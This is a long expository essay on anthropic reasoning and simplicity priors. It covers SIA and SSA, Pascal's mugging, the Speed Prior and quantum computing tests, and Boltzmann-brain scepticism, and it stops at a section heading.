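Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* discusses the last rule, which comes from Radford Neal. Under this rule, the likelihood of a world is the probability that somebody in it has your exact evidence, including your memories. In the example, that probability is one in both worlds. Suppose instead that each observer independently had only a 10^-30 chance of having your exact memories. The likelihoods would then be about 10^-20 for A and 10^-10 for B, and Neal's rule would agree with SIA.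 The agreement ends once a world is so big that somebody almost certainly has your memories. Beyond that size, Neal's rule has the same weakness as the rule that sets the likelihood to one wherever the evidence occurs.

### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA's preference for B is a mild version of a case Bostrom uses against SIA. Physicists have two theories that fit the data equally well. The first implies a trillion observers and the second a trillion trillion. A cheap experiment could distinguish between them, but a philosopher tells the physicists it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more probable. If they run the experiment anyway and the result favours the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher still considers the second a million times more probable.

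Bostrom considers this fatal to SIA. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, disagrees and compares existing to being a fish that somebody catches. Catching a fish is more likely in a full lake than in a nearly empty one, so a catch is evidence of a full lake. The comparison works only if you could have failed to exist even in a world containing someone with your evidence. Under SSA, this is impossible, and it is hard to say what process would correspond to the catching.

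The case also looks different if one counts everybody's bets. Suppose a fair coin chooses between the two theories, and everyone in the resulting world bets on the larger world. The expected number of winning bets is a trillion times the expected number of losing bets. That supports the philosopher if the aim is to maximise the number of people who are right, but there is still a one-half chance that the coin picks the smaller world and everyone loses.

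SIA gives a theory more weight only for extra observers who share our evidence. If the larger theory puts its additional people in places that look nothing like our surroundings, n(w) stays the same, and the philosopher has no reason to prefer that theory.

The most effective reply is that SSA has presumptuous results of its own. Suppose you know you are the first person ever to exist, and a fair coin will decide whether a million more people follow. You are the whole reference class if nobody follows and about a millionth of it otherwise. Before the toss, SSA therefore gives odds of about a million to one that nobody will follow, while SIA gives a probability of 1/2. The "doomsday argument" applies the same reasoning to humanity, concluding from our early place in human history that vast numbers of people probably won't come after us. According to Gunter, SIA was originally a way of escaping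 that argument.

SSA's mistake here seems worse than SIA's because it involves a fair coin, whose chances are known, unlike those of a pair of cosmologies. But that doesn't make the philosopher's certainty any more reasonable, and both rules could be wrong.

### Who could you have been?

Bostrom tries to avoid SSA's bad results by changing the reference class. In the beard example, *Observation Selection Theory* assigns people who are still in the dark to one class and people who have seen a black beard to another. A person who sees a black beard is then the only member of their class whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

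We can't shrink the class this way in general. If it contains only people with exactly your evidence, n(w)/r(w) is one in every world that has such a person, so under SSA an observation that somebody makes in every world no longer favors any world over another. For example, the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In a big enough universe where it was really 3.1, a few people with faulty instruments would still read 2.7. Our reading is evidence against 3.1 because such people would be rare in that universe, but their rarity doesn't affect the calculation if the class contains only people who read 2.7.

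So SSA needs a class of intermediate size, and the choice of class can change which world is ahead. Suppose world A also contains 10^20 simple robots that monitor their surroundings but don't share your evidence. If the class excludes the robots, A is still ahead by 1,024 to 1. If it includes them, people like you make up only a ten-billionth of the class in A, and B is ahead by about 10 million to 1. Tomasik doubts that "observer" has a definite enough meaning to settle such cases, and asks whether the term would cover a Python program that prints one of its own variables, or two mirrors facing each other.

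SIA has no reference class, but it still needs a test for whether two observers have the same evidence. In one of Tomasik's examples, Bob and Joe have identical experiences except for a yellow duck at the edge of Bob's vision. Bob's visual neurons process the duck, but none of his higher thoughts register it. Tomasik would treat the two as indistinguishable, since neither man could use the duck to tell which one he is. A stricter test that compared every neuron would distinguish them.

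### Why SIA has no total to divide by

SIA's weights become probabilities only after division by their sum, and under a simplicity prior that sum is infinite. Let w_m be a world with room for 10^(10^m) observers who have your evidence. Its program needs a fixed part, say 400 bits, plus a code for m. The code for room numbers in the UDASSA example takes at most 2 log₂ m + 1 bits, so

$$\sum_m P(w_m)\,n(w_m)\;\ge\;2^{-401}\sum_m \frac{10^{10^m}}{m^2}$$

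The first three terms on the right are roughly 10^-111, 10^-21 and 10^878, and the terms keep growing after that. If only a fixed fraction of the observers have your evidence, every term is multiplied by that fraction and the sum is still infinite. Dividing any one world's weight by the total therefore gives zero, so SIA makes you certain that your world is larger than any given finite size.

A forum discussion, *If we are using Solomonoff induction, won't the expected population be infinite?*, contains a shorter proof that needs only one hypothesis. Suppose the population is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds one to the expected population, which is therefore infinite. A short program can compute this distribution, so the Solomonoff prior gives it a positive weight p. The expected population under the whole prior is at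 least p times the expected population under this hypothesis, so it is infinite too.

Gunter's general formula shows why this affects SIA and not SSA. It gives each observer-moment σ a measure μ(σ), and sets the prior probability of being σ to

$$P(\sigma)=\frac{P(w_\sigma)\,\mu(\sigma)}{E}$$

where w_σ is the world that contains σ and E is the expected total measure of all observer-moments. SIA gives every observer-moment a measure of one, so E is the expected number of them. SSA makes the measures within each world add up to one, so E can't exceed one. The cap on pointer weights protects UDASSA in the same way.

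One could keep SIA and exclude every world above some size. But if the limit is 10^(10^5) observers, the largest world allowed outweighs the next largest in the series by a factor of about 10^90,000. The probabilities then depend almost entirely on where the limit is. A participant in the forum discussion suggests this might do little harm in practice, since few decisions depend on which of two absurdly large worlds we live in. The participant also asks what could justify such a limit, and nobody there answers.

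### The same problem with unbounded utilities

Peter de Blanc found a closely related problem with expected utility in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). If an agent has a computable utility function and gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its data, its expected utilities converge only if the function has an upper and a lower bound.

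De Blanc's proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs produces on a given input, ignoring those that never halt. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches all the data so far and then produces an outcome whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. The probabilities of these environments can't shrink fast enough to compensate, because a computable function bounds them from below. Infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum are therefore at least one in size, so the sum can't converge.

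The argument still works if the number of observers replaces utility. The main difference is that the number of observers is never negative, so the sum is infinite, whereas the sum is undefined for a utility function that is unbounded both above and below.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that interact repeatedly with their environment and lists some ways to avoid it. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function, and others are to exclude some computable environments or to use an uncomputable utility function. The 2009 theorem covers only agents that care about their own perceptions. De Blanc admits that this assumption is questionable, like supposing that people care about perceiving their families rather than about the families themselves.

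Bounded utilities don't repair SIA, since the number of observers has no natural bound. Dropping SIA and counting observers only when making decisions doesn't help much either. Tomasik argues that we should act as if the universe is very big, because more copies of us would then be acting and could do more good. If the good done is proportional to the number of copies, each world's contribution to expected utility is again proportional to P(w) times n(w), and the sum is again infinite.

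### The leverage penalty

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar problem, "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return to use powers from outside our universe to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100). If the story takes a thousand bits to specify, a simplicity prior gives it a probability of about 2^-1000, but the expected number of lives saved is still enormous. An agent that maximizes expected lives saved should therefore hand over the money.

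Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) develops a reply by the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can be in a position to decide what happens to N others. Suppose that at most ten people can share the responsibility for any outcome, and that at most ten such outcomes can settle one person's fate. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100/N chance of being responsible for the fates of N people. Yudkowsky calls this factor a "leverage penalty" and applies it on top of the usual penalty for complexity. The expected number of lives at stake is then at most

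$$\sum_w 2^{-K(w)}\cdot\frac{100}{N(w)}\cdot N(w)=100\sum_w 2^{-K(w)}\le 100$$

where N(w) is the number of people whose fate you might decide in w. Both penalties are necessary. With the leverage penalty alone, separate offers to save N people, N + 1 people, N + 2 people and so on would each add the same amount, and the sum would be infinite again.

The penalty makes some claims almost impossible to believe. Suppose the stranger opens a fiery hole in the sky to prove his powers. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. *Pascal's Muggle* estimates that the eyes deliver about a million bits a second after early processing, which adds up to about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could create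 a googolplex of people, so a colleague who applies the penalty has to reject them.

The penalty still allows us to believe ordinary astronomy. Yudkowsky supposes that the universe we can reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The penalty is then around 10^-68, or 226 bits, and the evidence from looking around a room on Earth can easily overcome it.

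The agent's behaviour can also be less foolish than its beliefs. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger's story is true than if it is false, the expected benefit of paying rises to about a billion lives, so the agent pays the five dollars while remaining almost certain that the story is false. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious and would prefer an agent that responded to such surprising evidence by checking whether its prior was wrong. He describes that step as underspecified and the whole problem as wide open.

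A prior over worlds is supposed to give believable answers about physics, so producing sensible payments does little to justify the penalty. The penalty also resembles SSA. If n of a world's N inhabitants have your evidence and your influence, dividing the world's weight equally among everyone leaves your position with 2^-K(w) × n/N. This is SSA's formula with all N people in the reference class, and rejecting the dark-energy equations is another case of the doomsday argument. Hanson's version can be stated in terms of causes and effects instead of observers, but it still makes an early and influential position improbable in a large world.

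### Thick wires and duplicate circuits

All these rules, except Neal's and the one that uses complexity alone, assume that a world contains a definite number of observers. Even for one mind running on one computer, the number depends on how we choose to count, which physics doesn't determine. *Observation Selection Theory* suggests dividing lives into equal stretches of subjective time, so doubling the clock speed of a computer that simulates a person doubles the number of observer-moments that person contributes to n(w) over any given hour.

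Exact copies are harder to count. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and in an infinite universe that already contained every possible brain state, nobody could cause any pain. The 2.7-kelvin reading would also lose its value as evidence there, since every possible experience would occur exactly once. SIA would change too, because n(w) would be one in every world where your fully specified evidence occurs, and the odds would be 1,024 to 1 for A over B.

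If copies do count, there has to be a point at which one mind becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious program:

1. Current flows along each wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through the wire, with no current crossing it.
3. A thin insulating sheet goes in where the plane was.
4. The two halves move far apart.

Bostrom concludes that the second mind appears when the insulation is added, since imagining a plane changes nothing and moving the halves apart only separates circuits that already work independently. The insulation prevents current from crossing the plane to get around a blockage. But no current was actually crossing, so on this view the number of minds depends on what would have happened if there had been a blockage.

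The insulation can also be partial. Suppose every logic gate has a duplicate, but each pair's outputs join before reaching the next pair. Bostrom counts one mind here, because a single gate is too simple to have experiences. As the separate stretches of circuit get longer, parts of the experience start to occur twice. In another version, the insulator lets signals through at random, and there is no clear point at which the second mind appears.

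The same difficulty arises without any copying. Suppose each gate in a computer gives the right output 99% of the time, and on one run all of them do. The program would certainly be running if the gates were perfectly reliable, but not if they ignored their inputs and the outputs were right only by luck. Bostrom finds a sharp boundary between these cases implausible and proposes that the number of minds can be a fraction, such as 0.85.

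The value of μ in Gunter's formula could be a fraction, but someone would have to specify which fraction. For a run of a thousand gate operations, the average reliability is 0.99, while the chance that every gate works is about 0.00004. Bostrom's argument requires only that the fraction vary smoothly with the quality of the gates, so it allows either number. Bostrom also considers the possibility that there is no fact about how many minds are present, in which case SIA's weights would have no definite values either.

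Suppose an observer runs on a computer two atoms thick, which is then split into two computers one atom thick, each running the same program. If the thick computer counts once, splitting it doubles the number of observers without changing any step of the computation. If it counts twice, observers on thicker computers count for more than observers on thinner ones. UDASSA counts it twice because a pointer can pick out either layer, so the total weight stays the same when the layers separate.

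Suppose each person in world A runs on a circuit thick enough to divide into 10^10 working strands. Counting strands instead of whole circuits raises A's population from 10^10 to 10^20, the same as B's. SIA's odds then change from 10 million to 1 for B to 1,024 to 1 for A. Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids the choice between counting strands and counting circuits because it considers only which computations a world runs, not how many times it runs them.

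## Weighting worlds by the computing time they need

The worlds that make SIA's total infinite have short programs that run for an extremely long time, since a program presumably needs at least one step to produce each observer. A prior that penalises running time as well as length would give such worlds much less weight. Schmidhuber proposed such a prior in 2000, the Speed Prior, based on a search procedure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin.

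### Sharing out the steps

The search runs in phases. In phase i, every program of length ℓ up to i restarts and runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program runs for one. Each new phase doubles each program's number of steps. A program of ℓ bits that needs t steps to print x therefore first succeeds in phase ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up.

The phased search is much faster than the dovetailing schedule in Schmidhuber's 1997 paper, which gives each program on the list half as much time as the one before it. A 20-bit program is roughly the millionth on a list of binary programs, so the dovetailing schedule slows it by a factor of about 2^1,000,000, compared with about 2^21 for the phased search.

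To turn the search into a prior, Schmidhuber gives phase i a probability of 2^-i, because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\text{ prints }x\text{ in phase }i}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor this equals the first sum below. They also propose the second, simpler prior, which divides each program's ordinary weight by its running time:

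$$S(x)\approx\sum_{p}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}\qquad\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here p ranges over the programs that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Length counts twice in Schmidhuber's version because a longer program succeeds in a later phase and also has less weight within that phase.

Suppose program A has 100 bits and takes 2^60 steps, while program B has 110 bits and takes 2^40. The Solomonoff prior gives A 1,024 times the weight of B, the simpler speed prior gives B 1,024 times the weight of A, and Schmidhuber's formula gives them equal weight.

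Under either speed prior, everything that takes more than t steps to compute has a combined weight of at most about 1/t. For the simpler version, this follows from replacing each running time with t, which can only increase the sum, and then applying Kraft's inequality to the program lengths.

### Prediction with a time penalty

A speed prior still predicts well if the data are easy to compute. Suppose an ℓ-bit program prints the first n bits of the data in n³ steps. Its weight under the simpler prior is 2^-ℓ/n³, so the prior's total penalty is at most ℓ + 3 log₂ n bits. For a billion bits of data, the time term adds only about 90 bits. Filan and colleagues prove that both priors make at most a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time.

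The two priors may differ when the data involve chance. A program that prints n particular coin flips has to contain them, so it is about n bits long. Schmidhuber's prior counts those bits twice, and the usual proof then gives no useful bound on the errors. Filan and colleagues prove a good bound for their own prior whenever the probabilities are easy to estimate. They suspect that Schmidhuber's prior has no such bound, but leave the question open.

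Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both speed priors are computable. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the other. No method can closely approximate either prior in polynomial time. If such a method existed, Putnam's trick of always writing down the less likely next bit would produce a sequence computable in polynomial time. The prior should make few errors on such a sequence, but it would predict every bit of this one wrong.

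### Which worlds lose weight

For a classical world the penalty is mild, since doubling the number of steps adds only one bit. According to Schmidhuber, physics allows at most about 10^51 operations per second per kilogram. If all the ordinary matter in the visible universe, roughly 10^53 kilograms, had computed at that rate since the big bang, it would have performed about 4 × 10^121 operations, for a penalty of 404 bits. By comparison, Hutter roughly guesses that the laws are 16,000 bits long.

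A speed prior does not seem to favour a fake universe in which only the Earth is real and the sky is a backdrop. By the same count, computing only the Earth saves 94 bits. The fake universe therefore gets more weight only if the instructions for a convincing sky take fewer than 94 extra bits, or 47 under Schmidhuber's formula, and they seem likely to need far more.

Quantum worlds get much less weight if the machine is classical. A general state of n two-level particles, or qubits, has 2^n amplitudes, and updating them one by one takes at least 2^n steps. For 10^80 particles, the penalty is at least 10^80 bits. A program that follows quantum theory in small systems and takes shortcuts in large ones would have far more weight, even if describing the shortcuts took a trillion bits.

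### Schmidhuber's predictions

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, assumes that a deterministic program computes our universe and that its history is a sample from the Speed Prior. He derives several predictions:

- The probability that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most about 2^-n.
- Apparently random events, such as the decay of neutrons, come from a fast pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random.
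- Large quantum computations will not work well, because they would need too many steps.

The first prediction is that the universe has at most about a one in a thousand chance of reaching an age of 14 trillion years. Nobody can check this prediction now, and it depends on the assumption that later moments take about as long to compute as earlier ones.

Researchers have looked for signs of a generator. Calude and Dinneen (2009), in *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?*, compared strings of 2^32 bits from two quantum sources with strings from two software packages and the digits of π. They found some statistically significant differences. In *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (2010), the quantum strings wandered farther from the starting point in a random-walk test, but two other tests showed no significant differences among the sources. These results are weak evidence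 against Schmidhuber's prediction, because a slight bias in a device could produce such a difference and a better generator than those tested might pass every test. Schmidhuber calls the prediction verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within a fixed time.

Bell tests put more pressure on it. In a Bell test, two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, each choose a measurement setting and record an outcome. The correlations are too strong for any deterministic model in which each outcome depends only on the local setting and on instructions prepared independently of the choices. A generator could reproduce them by letting Bob's outcome depend on Alice's setting, as long as the dependence stayed hidden. Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, prove that Alice and Bob can uncover it if they know a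 limit on the generator's running time:

1. In some rounds they use prearranged settings. Bob goes through a list of all programs within the time limit and picks the first that fits his outcomes so far.
2. In other rounds Alice's settings spell out a message. Bob uses his current program to work out her setting from his outcome.
3. A sequence that is too hard for the generator to predict determines which kind of round comes next, and the prearranged settings.

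After finitely many mistakes, Bob has a correct program. If the learning takes M rounds of T seconds each, the message travels faster than light when Alice and Bob are more than M × T light-seconds apart. Nobody has seen such a signal, but M has no known upper limit. If the generator's program has 100 bits, Bob may have to go through about 2^100 candidates.

A computed universe could also fake the correlations. *Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) shows that deterministic devices can do this if either experimenter chooses settings by a computable rule, and in a universe run by one program, every choice of setting is part of the computation. Alice and Bob could still expose a simple generator that ran separately from their own computers, but they might not be able to expose a program that used their future settings to fix the outcomes.

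The same loophole limits experiments that certify randomness. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) describes the first device-independent experiment to turn weak randomness into nearly perfect randomness, and *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) reports a similar experiment over a network with a 98-qubit processor. Both experiments begin with a source that is at least partly unpredictable, which a deterministic universe would not contain.

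### Quantum computers as of 2026

Quantum computers have improved a great deal since 2003. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, argues that they have already done calculations beyond the reach of classical machines. They sampled the outputs of random circuits on up to 98 qubits. As far as Hangleiter knows, classical simulations have matched the quality of only the first of these experiments, from 2019. Fewer than half of the researchers he informally polled agreed that quantum computers had achieved this advantage.

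Classical methods keep improving as well. IBM (2026) announced in July that its hardware had taken about 15 minutes to run a 70-qubit circuit that leading classical methods could not simulate in a feasible time. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) report in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that by November others had calculated the exact probabilities of all the hardware's samples. Qiu and colleagues also sampled two related circuits on eight graphics processors, at least as fast as the hardware and more accurately. In one of these circuits, half of the 70 output bits are fair coin flips, and the other half follow from a state with 2^35 amplitudes instead of 2^70. So the program that runs the universe could need far less computing time for a circuit than its number of qubits suggests.

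Even the 98-qubit experiments hardly test the Speed Prior. They involve about 2^98 amplitudes, while the rough total for the visible universe is 2^404 steps, so simulating them in full would add almost nothing to the universe's running time. The penalty would become noticeable at around 400 fully entangled qubits, or fewer if the fastest program for the rest of the universe needs fewer steps. Qiu and colleagues note that useful fault-tolerant machines do not yet exist, but Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports a failure rate of only 0.0005% on Quantinuum's Helios processor. If error correction continues to improve at larger sizes, the prediction will probably be false.

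### Why the observer count stays finite

A time penalty does repair SIA for worlds that halt. Let program p produce a complete world in t(p) steps, with n(p) observers who have your evidence. If each observer takes at least one step of their own, n(p) is at most t(p), and SIA's total under the simpler speed prior is

$$\sum_p \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)}\,n(p)\;\le\;\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)}\;\le\;1$$

The last inequality is Kraft's. Schmidhuber's version has even smaller terms, so its total is also finite. In the series of worlds with 10^(10^m) observers, each world now contributes at most 2^-400 times the weight of the code for m. Those code weights add up to one, so the series contributes at most 2^-400.

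This solution depends on observers not sharing computing steps. The steps in a run of length t have 2^t subsets, and a very liberal definition of an observer could count a large share of those subsets.

When running time grows in proportion to population, the penalty cancels SIA's bonus. The presumptuous philosopher then has no reason to prefer the theory with a trillion trillion observers to the one with a trillion. The penalty also makes Pascal's mugger much less persuasive. Saving a googolplex of lives requires a world that runs for at least a googolplex of steps, so the mugger's story, if it takes 1,000 bits to describe, adds at most 2^-1000 to the expected number of lives saved.

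However, the penalty shares a fault with Hanson's leverage penalty. The physicist with the dark-energy equations can now accept them, but has to be practically certain, regardless of any telescope data, that the universe will end before our descendants create a googolplex of people.

The repair also works only for quantities that grow no faster than running time. If an agent's utility grew as the square of running time, its expected utility could still be infinite.

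### The choice of machine and the maker's budget

The invariance theorem limits how much K varies between machines, but no similar limit applies to running times. Filan and colleagues assume only that one machine can simulate another with polynomial overhead, and a single-tape machine may need the square of the time. For a universe of 2^404 steps, squaring the time raises the penalty from 404 bits to 808, and the increase is greater for larger universes. This does little harm to prediction, where it only doubles a logarithmic term, but it can change which of two worlds gets more weight.

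Weighting worlds by computing time can fail to keep SIA's total finite if the machine does many things at once. A cellular automaton updates all its cells in one tick. A pattern that spreads from a small seed through a three-dimensional grid can fill about t³ cells after t ticks, so the number of observers per tick has no upper limit. On a quantum machine, n measurements with two equally likely outcomes each take about n steps and create 2^n branches. If the observers in every branch count equally, SIA's total can again be infinite. A quantum machine would also remove the penalty on quantum worlds, and with it the prediction that quantum computers will fail.

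Schmidhuber gives less weight to universes that take longer to compute because he assumes that whoever runs them has limited resources. He imagines himself in that position and says he would choose the fastest method. His 1997 paper made the opposite assumption, that the Great Programmer "does not worry about computation time". No observation so far favours either assumption, and someone who thinks, as Tegmark does, that universes exist without anybody running them has no reason to weight them by computing time.

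Even if the maker's resources are limited, the exact form of the penalty is a further assumption. Schmidhuber describes a procedure that tosses a coin until it lands heads and doubles its time limit with each toss. The average time limit is infinite, like the expected population under SIA, which makes the procedure an odd choice for a maker with limited computing power. A milder penalty, such as one over the square root of t, wouldn't make SIA's total finite.

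Worlds that never halt have an infinite running time and get no weight. A universe that stops after its last star burns out has some weight, while one that continues forever as empty space has none, although nobody in either could tell the difference. Schmidhuber's prior gives weight to every finite beginning of an endless history. But if such a history contains one new observer with your evidence per step, and the maker's coin determines when it stops, the expected number of observers is again infinite, because a run of 2^k steps has probability 2^-k and contains 2^k observers. Dividing by t² instead of t would make the expected number finite, but each doubling of the universe's lifetime would then divide its probability by four instead of two.

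## Boltzmann brains and worlds that undermine their own evidence

A universe that never ends may spend almost all of its history as nearly empty space. If the little that remains keeps fluctuating at random, it will occasionally form a conscious brain with false memories of a life on Earth. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who studied such fluctuations in the nineteenth century. Given enough time, these brains would vastly outnumber the observers who evolved on planets. This is a problem for simplicity priors, because an endless future takes few bits to describe.

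### How often a brain would appear

In Boltzmann's definition, the entropy of a state is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look like it. A gas has far more evenly mixed arrangements than orderly ones, so it moves towards high entropy and stays close to the maximum, with occasional drops. According to Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, the probability of a drop of size ΔS is

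$$P(\Delta S)\propto e^{-\Delta S}$$

Each extra unit divides the probability by about 2.7, so small fluctuations are far more common than large ones.

Boltzmann suggested that everything we see might be a fluctuation in a universe otherwise in equilibrium. The astronomer Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that a much smaller fluctuation would be enough to produce physicists. If Boltzmann were right, we should find disorder wherever we look for the first time, but we keep finding more order with telescopes. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* points out that his suggestion would also make historical records unreliable, because they would be more likely to form by chance than to come from the even less probable past they seem to describe.

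The problem returned after 1998, when astronomers found that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If so, the universe approaches de Sitter space, which is almost empty but has a temperature of about 10^-33 electronvolts. Carroll treats it as a very cold gas and estimates ΔS by dividing a brain's mass, expressed as energy, by this temperature. A brain with 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons has an energy of roughly 6 × 10^32 electronvolts, so ΔS is about 10^66. The waiting time is then around e^(10^66) years, which Carroll rounds to 10^(10^66), a number so large that measuring in seconds instead would make no visible difference.

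Carroll compares two universes, each the size of our observable universe. Universe A lasts 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our universe, and has practically no Boltzmann brains. Universe B lasts e^(10^122) seconds, about as long as de Sitter space would take to return close to an earlier state, and has about e^(10^122) of them. Both have the same ordinary observers, between 10^11 and 10^124 of them. These numbers are so far apart that the exact definition of a brain hardly matters.

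Evolution does not change the comparison. It produces brains readily on Earth because our surroundings started with very low entropy. A system at equilibrium is far less likely to fluctuate into a whole biosphere than into a single brain.

### From cosmology to false memories

The sceptical argument, as Pittard sets it out in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, goes roughly like this:

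1. Scientific evidence supports a cosmology in which most of the brains that ever share your brain's recent states are Boltzmann brains.
2. Brains in the same physical state have the same experiences.
3. If your evidence fits two observers in the same world, you should think you are equally likely to be either.
4. So you are probably a Boltzmann brain, and your memories are probably false.

The third step is an indifference principle that Pittard calls Center Indifference.

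Checking whether your surroundings persist would not rule out that you are a Boltzmann brain. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) note in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* that almost all Boltzmann brains in your present state would see their surroundings dissolve very quickly. Yours will presumably still be there in a minute, but by then you will have only a memory of the check, and in universe B most observers with that memory are Boltzmann brains too.

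One can also reject a premise. Some philosophers hold that your evidence includes facts about your surroundings, such as the fact that you are sitting on a chair, and that no isolated brain has this evidence. Others think that consciousness requires an evolutionary past. Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield reject the indifference principle. They argue that it would absurdly limit how strongly evidence could support a cosmology dominated by Boltzmann brains, even for someone known to be an ordinary observer. Pittard agrees that this limit would be absurd but attributes it to another of their premises, about what a Boltzmann brain's evidence could show.

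### Whether the argument defeats itself

Your evidence for the cosmology in step 1 consists of memories and records. If you are a Boltzmann brain, they formed at random and give you no reason to believe the cosmology. Carroll therefore calls such theories "cognitively unstable", meaning that they can't be both true and justifiably believed. He recommends giving them a prior of zero or close to it.

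Azhar and colleagues agree about the instability but not about the prior. They compare a theory T₁, in which everyone with your evidence is an ordinary observer, with a theory T₂, in which only a tiny fraction q of them are. If T₂ has prior probability p₂, the probability that T₂ is true and you are an ordinary observer is q × p₂, which is negligible because q is tiny. T₂ is therefore very unlikely to be both true and useful to a scientist. That is a good reason not to work on T₂, but it doesn't change the probability of T₂, which a prior over worlds still has to specify.

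Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. In his example, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you believe contains aspirin, then read on the label that the pill makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on labels. Although it seems that you can trust the label only if it is wrong, its weight as evidence under Bayes' rule depends only on how likely you were to see this text under each hypothesis. If you were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that nothing else could affect your vision, you should conclude that you took the drug. If the label instead describes a drug that makes people see 100 random characters, being able to read it is strong evidence that you didn't take that drug, and that something else is wrong, such as a labelling error.

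Elga applies the same method to your total present experience, E. An ordinary human in a small universe is not very likely to have E, because E includes apparent evidence that the universe is large. But a Boltzmann brain is probably far less likely to have E, since its experiences could be almost anything. E then favours the small universe, and the calculation does not undermine itself. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, also holds that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject these theories. Azhar and colleagues reply that Page's argument seems to require that readers could check it even if they were Boltzmann brains. Their worry about trusting one's own reasoning is fair, but it applies to every argument on the subject, including their own.

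Elga's conclusion requires you to believe that the universe is small even though your scientific evidence seems to show that it is large. Pittard argues that if the universe is small, either cosmologists' data are misleading or you are wrong about what cosmologists have found, perhaps because you are dreaming. He compares the second possibility to seeing 100 ordinary coins all land tails, when a very realistic dream might be a better explanation than luck. He thinks a dream might also be the better explanation if the evidence for a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains became as strong as the evidence for other galaxies, but he concedes that the present evidence is much too weak for that.

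### What records of the past assume

In *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) examine why anyone trusts records. They model the entropy of the universe as a random process with the same rules in both directions of time. These rules don't determine a likely history until someone specifies the entropy at one or more moments.

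If we specify only that entropy is low today, expected entropy rises towards both the future and the past, and our records are probably the result of a fluctuation. If we specify only that entropy was very low at the Big Bang, an assumption called the "past hypothesis", expected entropy rises from then on, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. Wolpert and colleagues point out that each choice fixes the entropy at a single moment and that the process itself gives no reason to prefer either.

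They recommend using all the data we consider reliable, which gives a value for both moments and can rule out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. But our evidence about the Big Bang comes from present records, and we usually justify trusting those records by the second law. Their analysis leaves this circularity in place and shows that the reliability of records has to come from the prior.

A world hypothesis can supply part of what is missing by including a low-entropy starting state. In such a world the Big Bang happened and many records of it are accurate. But if that world goes on forever, Boltzmann brains with identical records may appear later, and the starting state does not determine whether you are one of them.

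### Physics that might prevent them

Boltzmann brains may never form. In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014) argue that a region of de Sitter space settles into a quantum state that doesn't change with time. Measurements of such a state would give varying results, as they do for an electron in an atom, but empty space contains no measuring device and no process that assembles a brain.

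The argument fails if the region is a closed system with a finite-dimensional space of quantum states, because the region would then keep returning close to earlier states, like a gas in a box. Which description is correct depends on an unfinished theory of quantum gravity and on what counts as an event in quantum theory. Carroll discusses an alternative view on which almost any cosmology contains Boltzmann brains, even one whose empty space has a temperature of zero.

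Empty space could also decay into a lower-energy form before many brains appear. The decay would spread in bubbles at nearly the speed of light. For the decay to keep up with the expansion of space, about one bubble would have to form every ten billion years in each region the size of the observable universe. Carroll puts the chance of such a bubble reaching the Earth in a given century at about one in 100 million. Measurements of the Higgs boson leave open the possibility of such a decay.

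*Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* points out that such arguments apply within one model of physics. A reasoner who is unsure of the laws of physics must also give weight to models in which the brains do form, and a prior over all programs includes many such models.

### What a prior over worlds does with them

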